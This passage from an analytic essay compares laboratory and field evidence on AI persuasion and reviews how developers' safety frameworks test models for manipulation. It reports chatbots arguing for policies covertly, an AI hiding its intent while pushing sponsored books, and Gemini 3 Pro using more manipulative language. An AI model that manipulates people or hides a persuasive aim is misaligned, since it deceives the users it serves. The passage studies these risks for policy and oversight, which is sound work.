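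The formula assumes that people who pay attention in ordinary life are as easy to persuade as people in the experiment. Kalla points out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. If the attentive 30% moved by 2 points instead of 5, the total would fall to 2,000. For fraud, the formula may underestimate the effect, because someone who keeps answering a stranger's messages about investments is probably easier to persuade than the average person.

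Economists often run the calculation backwards, from a field result to the effect on each person reached:

persuasion rate = change in the share who act / (extra share of people reached × share who would not have acted anyway)

Estimating a persuasion rate in the field requires knowing how many people the message reached. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, estimates a persuasion rate of 0.94% for donations if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have. If it reached only a tenth of them, the estimate is 9.45%.

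### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The best model for this kind of estimate is a study of ordinary news stories. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments with Facebook's viewing data to estimate how stories about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated.

The researchers started with two survey experiments, which VaccineNation describes in detail. In one, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single piece lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The other experiment tested 90 widely shared vaccine articles on 10,122 people. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and surprise. The only quality that consistently predicted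 a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.

The researchers then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 popular vaccine links on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of users who viewed the link. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones. According to MIT Sloan (2024), one mainstream article about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all flagged stories combined.

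Multiplying 8.7 million views by 1.5 points and dividing by Facebook's 233 million American users gives a rough estimate of 0.06 points lost per user from flagged stories. The study estimated a total loss of 2.3 points per user from flagged and unflagged stories, with unflagged stories accounting for 46 times as much as flagged ones. That puts the loss from flagged stories at about 0.05 points, close to the rough estimate.

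The rough sum does not account for people who scrolled past the headline or soon forgot it. If the published estimate does not either, 2.3 points is probably too high for the links studied. But the data excluded photographs, videos and posts without links, so the total for all vaccine content could be higher. The 46-to-1 ratio is more reliable than either total, because inattention and forgetting should shrink the effects of both kinds of story by similar proportions.

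The study measured intentions to get vaccinated, and many of the most influential stories were factually accurate. Some readers of the story about the doctor probably concluded that the vaccine had killed him, and they would have been deceived by a true statement. Others may have just become more cautious.

A version for AI-generated media would need data that Allen and colleagues did not have. The platform would have to supply data on views of photographs and videos, preferably including how long each item was on screen. Researchers would need to sample from everything people saw, because a sample of flagged fakes would leave out the ones that fooled the fact-checkers. They would then show volunteers some of the items, ask whether the events shown had really happened, and ask again a few weeks later. Another group would see a fake made without AI that presented the same claim, so that researchers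 could measure what AI added.

Extending the results to untested items would probably be harder than it was for vaccines. All the Facebook stories concerned one decision, so one quality of the headline could predict much of the effect. No single quality is likely to predict the effects of both a fake bridge collapse and a fake confession by a politician. A study of fakes about one subject, such as a particular election or earthquake, would be easier.

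### What it costs to persuade a voter

For chatbots, attention is the hardest term in the formula to get. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a three-minute video of a teacher, or an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

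The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of toilets, and the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage over the human persuaders, and the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost in a real campaign. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest guess, 1%, which reduced the lasting 5-point effect to 0.05 points. At 5 cents per viewing, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

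Recruiting people to talk to the chatbot, through Meta ads with and without a $1 reward and through the survey platform Prolific, cost $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation. Dividing by the 5-point effect gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper than advertising.

That comparison reduces the video's effect by 99% but leaves the chatbot's unchanged, an imbalance the researchers acknowledge. If the video kept 14% of its survey effect, the experts' median guess, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot even if the chatbot kept its full effect. The chatbot is cheaper only if the video keeps less than about 2%. The researchers also used practitioners' estimate of the price of advertising. At Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings, the video would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, even with the 99% reduction.

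The finding about engagement doesn't depend on the discount. The paid Meta advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million Americans saw it and responded at the same rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, if the survey effect held, 57,000 votes. The real number could be lower, because people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

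### Reaching people is only part of the gap

Kalla's eight-week experiment measured laboratory and field effects in the same group of people, so it shows what happened to the laboratory effect in the field. Its chatbot secretly argued about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose this policy because it could come up naturally in conversations about work and money and few Americans have firm views on it.

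Even so, only a third of the people assigned to the secretly persuasive chatbot had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics of conversation to everyone's app. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject, but it came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

Being assigned to this chatbot raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as much as people did after the single open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was only 0.069. So even someone who knew exactly how many people the chatbot would reach, and applied the laboratory effect to them, would have predicted an effect about five times too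 large.

The message itself was weaker in ordinary use. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Forgetting may also have reduced the effect. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the 0.068 for everyone reached. But this comparison was not randomized, because the openings came from people's own conversations.

 

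### How much effects shrink elsewhere

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, collected 217 comparisons of laboratory and field effects in psychology from 82 meta-analyses. Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, reports that the overall correlation between the two was 0.71. It was 0.89 for work psychology and 0.53 for social psychology, which includes most research on persuasion. In 30 of the 217 comparisons, the field effect went in the opposite direction from the laboratory effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Large laboratory effects predicted field effects better than small ones did.

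Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated even if they differ greatly in size. If every field effect were exactly a tenth of its laboratory effect, the correlation would be 1.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared the effects of nudges in trials published in academic journals with their effects in trials run by government teams. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reworded reminder letter. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government teams, covering 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

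The government result is about a sixth of the academic average, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to publish the trials that found large effects. Without that 70%, the academic average would be about 3.6 points, and the government result would be nearly two-fifths of it. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges themselves.

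Political advertising shows a similar problem. The teacher's video raised support for a college policy by 13 points in a survey, while field experiments on campaigning found an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. These results differ in more than setting, because voters also know more about candidates than about college fees. In 59 experiments that Kalla cites, campaign advertisements also had small effects on opinions of candidates, even though the researchers showed people the advertisements.

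| Comparison | Controlled effect | Effect in ordinary use | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on basic income, Kalla | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.034 standard deviations | 9% |
| Nudges, DellaVigna and Linos | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 16% |
| Campaign video, experts' median guess in Chen and colleagues | 5 points | 0.7 points | 14% |

The three percentages are close, but they describe different things. One concerns a chatbot that has to wait for an opportunity, one concerns bias in academic publishing, and one is a guess. None involves fake photographs or cloned voices, and none measures false belief. Multiplying a deepfake experiment's result by 14% would therefore give a number that looks precise but has little evidence to support it.

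### Why laboratories overstate effects

Paying participants for their attention is probably the main reason laboratory experiments overstate the effects of political persuasion. Kalla cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Hackenburg's team, whose experiments in *Science* found some of the largest effects, called people's limited willingness to hold long political discussions a "critical bottleneck".

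Experiments also tend to leave out the opposing arguments that voters would hear in a real campaign. This omission probably causes less error for fraud, because a scam victim may hear no opposing message, particularly if the scammer has told them to keep the matter secret.

### Why laboratories can understate them

Most experiments test a single exposure. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, describe a widely accepted view that the effects of partisan media fade after one exposure but build up over several. Kalla's results give little support to this view when a chatbot mentions something only briefly. The effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but they were not persuaded more. Repetition may matter much more in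 romance scams, where the messages are longer and more personal and each one builds on the last.

Experimenters may also target people less well than a real deceiver would. Scientific American describes three studies with more than 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to personality got 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These are relative increases, so a 50% rise could mean three purchases per thousand people instead of two. In Hackenburg's political experiments, personal information added only 0.4 points. But a fraudster can also choose whom to approach, and a list of people who have already paid one scammer could help more than any rewording of the message.

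Volunteers may be on their guard because they know they are in a study, but this does not always help them notice persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a real book to keep. When the AI actively promoted sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants chose one, but only 17.9% noticed any persuasion. When the AI also concealed its intent, 9.5% noticed. A shopping assistant's customers have already asked for a recommendation, which is an advantage Kalla's chatbot lacked.

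Low stakes could make laboratory effects either larger or smaller than effects in the field. Someone choosing a free book has little reason to check the AI's claims, and might be more careful with a pension. But a real victim may fail to check a claim because they are afraid that their daughter is in jail, and no experiment can make a volunteer believe that.

Published results also lag behind the models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the immigration test in August 2025 with 2025 models. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The earlier experiments had found no advantage for AI, so a forecast based on them would have been out of date within months.

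Even a current average effect may not hold for other users. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot naively believed whatever official sources told it. Wardle and colleagues argue that persuasion depends on such beliefs about AI, which vary from person to person and which most experiments do not measure.

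### Predicting which model or message is worse

Ranking two models is easier than predicting how many people either will persuade. If both would reach the same people, hold their attention equally well and have equally lasting effects, these factors cancel out, and the ratio of the models' effects is the same in the field as in the laboratory. In their August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues found fairly consistent rankings on two issues.

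| Model | Effect on immigration (points) | Effect on minimum wage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

The two weakest models swapped places, but the gap between them could have been due to chance on both issues. Prompt rankings were less stable. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked best in Hackenburg's experiments, reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other three models did slightly better with it. A ranking can also depend on which outcome is measured, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that effects on opinions and on actions did not match.

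Laboratory rankings fail to carry over to the field when the other terms in the formula differ. Flagged vaccine stories did more harm per view than unflagged ones but far less in total, because few people saw them. A chatbot's style could have a similar effect by changing how many users stay for its argument. Suppose one model moves people by 10 points but only 2% of users stay, while another moves them by 6 points and 5% stay. Per 1,000 users, the first changes two minds and the second changes three, although the first would score higher in any laboratory test that paid people to stay.

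Some evidence supports such a trade-off. Kalla's team generated openly persuasive replies to messages that users had sent to the secretly persuasive chatbot, then scored both sets of replies with a model trained to predict what users prefer. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower. To test whether laboratory rankings hold despite this trade-off, researchers would need to give several models to randomly chosen groups of ordinary users, record who keeps talking, and compare the results with the same models' laboratory scores.

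## What this means for dangerous-capability thresholds

AI developers can't wait for fraud statistics or election studies before deciding whether to release a model, because that evidence appears only after the public has used it. Several have promised to test models for particular dangerous abilities before release and to add safeguards if they find them. Tests for manipulation rely mostly on laboratory experiments, which are more useful for ranking models than for predicting how many people a model will deceive.

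### How a threshold works

A developer first names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it commits to extra safeguards, and tests each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer might monitor accounts more strictly or guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely. The developer releases the model only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

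In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third leading AI company to adopt a framework of this kind, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set a level by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to cause that harm.

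A new model could cross a critical level between two rounds of testing, so DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. If the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 and models gain up to 10 points between tests, the alert threshold should be 70 or lower. If the test can also underestimate a model by 5 points, the threshold should be 65 or lower.

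Reaching an alert threshold does not automatically trigger safeguards. Staff first assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they can change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders can check the change only if they know the old and new values.

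### Conversations count, but most circulating fakes do not

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The company still labels it "exploratory" in version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. The definition does not specify the contexts or how large a change counts as substantial.

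The change in beliefs and behaviour also has to happen through "interactions with the model". Google DeepMind (2026) confirms in a post about its manipulation research that the threshold concerns direct interactions between people and AI. A chatbot that courts someone for weeks and steers them into a fake investment would count, even if the victim thinks it is a person. The picture of the damaged bridge in Lancaster would not count, because the people who saw it never interacted with the model that made it. The same goes for the AI-written articles on DC Weekly, the recorded call in Joe Biden's cloned voice and the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms.

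Some cases are harder to classify. A victim is in something close to a conversation with the model if a scammer pastes its replies into a chat, but not if the scammer only uses it to correct his spelling. But the threshold largely leaves out fakes that one person makes and others pass around. Google may still prohibit these fakes under its other policies, which cover risks outside the framework.

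The harm must also be additional, which DeepMind defines as beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. This is close to the comparison needed to judge AI's contribution. It also means that a model could count as adding harm even if rival models could do the same. DeepMind can consider rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. DeepMind set these levels for weapons and for risks from misaligned models, but not for manipulation. A model that helped criminals steal modest sums from many people would therefore not reach any threshold in the framework until the total harm became severe.

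### The decision on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind first reported applying the manipulation threshold in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). For the main test, the company recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments on the topic. Researchers measured how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

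The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards on most measures. But Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results did not come near the alert threshold. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for manipulation. It had not reached any other critical level either, so the company considered it acceptable to release.

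The comparison with the earlier model is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points for an outcome that half of people show, so Gemini 3 Pro could have been several points more effective without the test detecting it. Small gains can also add up. If each of five successive models were 4 points more effective than the last, no single comparison would be likely to show a significant difference, but the fifth would be 16 points more effective than the first. Comparing every model with the same cards, as well as with the previous model, would make this drift easier to notice.

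DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. The company gave this result less weight because the threshold concerns how well a model manipulates people when someone misuses it, and the extra manipulative language did not seem to make the model more effective. That reasoning follows from the threshold's definition, but ordinary users who ask for help with a decision have reason to care about the increase.

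Outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. They measured what the model would write, so they could not tell whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

### An alert threshold without a published number

DeepMind's account of the Gemini 3 Pro manipulation tests does not give the alert threshold as a number. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that the new model's largest odds ratio for changing beliefs, compared with a baseline without AI, was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither model reached the alert threshold. If DeepMind sets that threshold as an odds ratio on this measure, it must be above 3.6, but the card does not show how far above.

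The exact value of the alert threshold could matter. In DeepMind's larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants, one comparison with cards gave an odds ratio of 4.76. If the threshold were 4, the same model would have scored below it in one study and above it in the other. The studies covered different topics and groups of people, and DeepMind may combine several measures with expert judgement. Still, outsiders can't tell whether the larger study should have changed the decision.

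An odds ratio also does not show how many people a model affects. If 20% of people change their minds after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 means 47% do so after talking to the model, a gain of 27 percentage points. If only 2% change their minds after reading the cards, the same ratio means about 7% do so after talking to the model, a gain of 5 points. Publishing these percentages alongside the alert threshold would let others judge how cautious the threshold is.

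Some later models did not get a separate manipulation test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the company judged the newer model to have no meaningful new abilities relevant to the framework. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) used similar reasoning for audio tools that translate and transcribe speech. That seems sensible for transcription, but it would be less convincing for a model that holds spoken conversations. Participants in DeepMind's large study typed to the chatbot, and a voice may persuade people differently.

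Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. They cover threat models, the assessment against the critical level and independent testing. The separate chapter on how well safeguards work has headings for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation. This is only indirect evidence that the model did not need special safeguards against manipulation, since DeepMind could also rely on its general safeguards.

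### Other developers and the European Union

Other developers have made different choices, and the European Union has its own list of risks.

| Organisation and document | How it treats manipulation | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, framework of April 2026 | Exploratory threshold | Experiments on people, plus automated tests |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Outside the framework, under usage rules and monitoring | None required by the framework |
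| Anthropic, policy of October 2024 | Recognised as a risk, but without a threshold | None required by the policy |
| xAI, tests of Grok 4 in 2025 | One of several behaviours tested | A game between two models |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A systemic risk that signatories must assess | Tests that the developer chooses |

OpenAI used to have a threshold for persuasion. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical on four risks, including persuasion. The company promised not to release a model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. It rated its o1 model medium for persuasion after human raters placed the model's arguments at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies on r/ChangeMyView.

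In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The revised version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

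For fraud, the existing records support OpenAI's decision, because all the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, cost $20.9 billion. But a definition based on deaths and dollars is poorly suited to elections, because a fake that changed the result of a national election would do serious harm that can't be measured in either.

In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the ability too poorly understood. Anthropic does ban influence operations in its usage rules, and it publishes reports on some of the accounts it closes.

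xAI, the developer of Grok, has tested manipulation with a game called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word without guessing what the word is. The game is cheap enough to repeat for every model. However, it measures success at tricking software in a single artificial task. A model could be bad at this game and still be good at persuading a pensioner to move her savings.

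The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The Code's description emphasises conversations, but it is broader than DeepMind's threshold and could include fakes that circulate among third parties.

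OpenAI signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. The Code has also influenced how companies organise their policies. A developer's framework from late 2025, hosted by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), uses the same four risks as its primary categories. But the Code lets signatories define what level of risk is unacceptable, so two companies could test equally persuasive models and reach opposite decisions.

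### What a test before release cannot measure

Severe harm depends on how many people a model reaches and what they do afterwards. Suppose a scammer's chatbot persuades an extra 1% of the people who talk to it to send $5,000 each. The additional loss is $50,000 if 1,000 people talk to it and $500 million if 10 million do, but a test before release would give the same result in both cases.

Developers can estimate the missing numbers for a model that is not yet in use, but nobody has measured them. The best available substitute is experience with earlier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. Outside experiments, it found documented cases of AI manipulation but no sign that it was widespread, and said that it might increase as models improved.

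That is a fair judgement of the recorded evidence, and some later results support it. For example, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot had a small effect. But field data have several weaknesses as a basis for decisions about new models.

Field data on deception arrive late. OpenAI exposed the invented Western journalists in October 2026, more than a year after their first articles appeared. DeepMind went from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon in less time. Field data also combine the output of many models, so a rise in fraud may be weak evidence about any one of them. And counts of AI-generated media include a lot of material that was never meant to deceive, such as half of the 2024 election cases that Kapoor and Narayanan examined.

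The absence of recorded harm can also be misleading. Suppose investigators catch 30 of 100 deceptive campaigns one year and, because the fakes have improved, only 30 of 200 the next. The recorded number stays the same although the real number has doubled. An effect can also stay small for years because operators have trouble reaching people, then grow quickly when somebody finds a way to do it. Spending on AI-generated political ads in the United States, for example, rose from almost nothing in the 2024 election cycle to well over $100 million in 2026.

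DeepMind's framework allows for this kind of evidence, but in a way that could make the problem worse. When a model has reached a critical level, staff can consider how often related misuse has happened and require weaker safeguards if it has been rare. This makes sense for harms that are hard to hide, but there may be few known cases of manipulation only because few people were caught.

### A cautious threshold based on laboratory results

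One response is to accept that laboratory results are all a developer has before release, and set the threshold low enough to allow for the uncertainty. This matters most for models with freely downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw them after discovering a problem.

The best argument for this approach is that laboratory experiments usually overstate political persuasion, so a low score is fairly reassuring, even though a high score is a poor measure of the size of the harm. This reasoning is weaker for fraud, which experiments may understate.

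The main objection to a cautious threshold is that it may cover nearly every capable model. AI has already persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters and professional fundraisers in controlled conversations, so a threshold set at the level of skilled humans would apply to models already in use. If every new model exceeds the threshold, it no longer helps a developer decide which models need more protection.

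False alarms also do harm. Explaining evidence clearly and answering objections can help a model mislead a voter, but also teach a student or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Safeguards that made a model less persuasive in general would reduce these benefits, while those aimed at misuse, such as checking who is running thousands of political conversations, would affect ordinary users less.

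Developers could also agree on a standard set of topics and comparison materials before a model is ready, so that no company could make its model look safer by choosing favorable ones. This would make results from different companies comparable too.

### Usage rules and monitoring without a threshold

OpenAI's approach since April 2025 does not require predicting harm from experimental results. The company forbids certain uses, looks for people who break the rules and closes their accounts.

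Usage rules have an advantage over DeepMind's threshold because they cover fakes that circulate among third parties. A developer can forbid users to make fake news sites or clone a politician's voice whether or not the model is unusually persuasive. The rules also apply to every model, including older ones that no threshold would catch. They can treat a campaign volunteer drafting a leaflet differently from an operator running fifty false identities, which matters because the harm from a fake depends heavily on who uses it and how they distribute it.

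Monitoring begins only after release. Without a threshold, the developer has not committed to measuring a new model's ability to manipulate people, or to delaying release because of any test result. A model with a sudden jump in this ability could therefore reach the public before anyone at the company noticed. Monitoring also covers only the developer's own services, so an operator who loses an account can continue unseen with another model.

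Developers need usage rules whether or not they have a threshold, particularly for pictures, recordings and articles. These rules are a poor replacement for testing chatbots, because an experiment on conversations before release can show, at modest cost, whether a new model is much more effective than the last one.

### Letting field evidence trigger a review

The third option combines the two kinds of evidence. A developer would test each model before release, then commit to reassessing it if certain real-world indicators changed. Several of the measurements already discussed could serve as these indicators, though each misses some cases.

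| Field indicator | What a rise could mean | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of what platform users view | More people encounter deceptive AI fakes | Private messages, and whether viewers believed the fakes |
| Polls of people who saw a fake and similar people who did not | Fakes deceive more of the people who see them | Fakes that nobody has identified, and what viewers do later |
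| Audited samples of fraud complaints | AI plays a part in more losses | Unreported fraud, and scams that would have worked without AI |
| Surveys of bank customers with blocked or disputed payments | More people act on false stories | Payments outside the banking system |
| Accounts that developers close for deception | More operators use a particular model | Downloadable models, and operators who avoid detection |
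| Repeated experiments with ordinary chatbot users | Models change more minds in normal use | Fraud and other harms that would be unethical to test |

Only the last two rows can show much about a particular company's model. The others are useful for the industry as a whole, so regulators or a shared body would be better placed than a single developer to collect that data.

A trigger needs a numerical threshold chosen in advance and a sample large enough to detect when it is crossed. Suppose a developer promises a new assessment if the share of fraud complaints in which a chatbot conducted the conversation rises by half. With 500 randomly chosen complaints in each period, a rise from 10% to 15% would seldom happen by chance, but a rise from 2% to 3% easily could. Investigators would need about 3,800 complaints in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the second rise. An indicator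 is therefore least sensitive while the problem is still rare, when an early warning would help most.

The triggers should count evidence of deception rather than evidence of AI. Every popular satirical video would raise a count of AI-generated posts, which could set off repeated, pointless reviews. Counting only items that a sample of viewers took for real would exclude most satire but still include jokes that enough people believed.

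The most serious objection is that the review may come too late. By the time the figures show a clear rise, criminals may have used the model for a year, and if its weights are public, the review can only inform decisions about the next model. Attribution is also difficult, because each developer can argue that someone else's system caused the rise. Developers also hold some of the most useful data, and a company has little reason to look hard for problems if it expects finding them to lead to a costly review.

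These objections are strongest against using field data to decide whether a model is safe. They matter less if field data can only add caution. A rise in an indicator would prompt an earlier reassessment, but a flat indicator would not justify skipping tests or weakening safeguards. Under that rule, missed incidents would leave a developer no worse off than if it had relied on laboratory results alone, and a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary review. The laboratory threshold would still have to be cautious for models with downloadable weights. It could be somewhat higher for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict the model after release if the review finds a problem.
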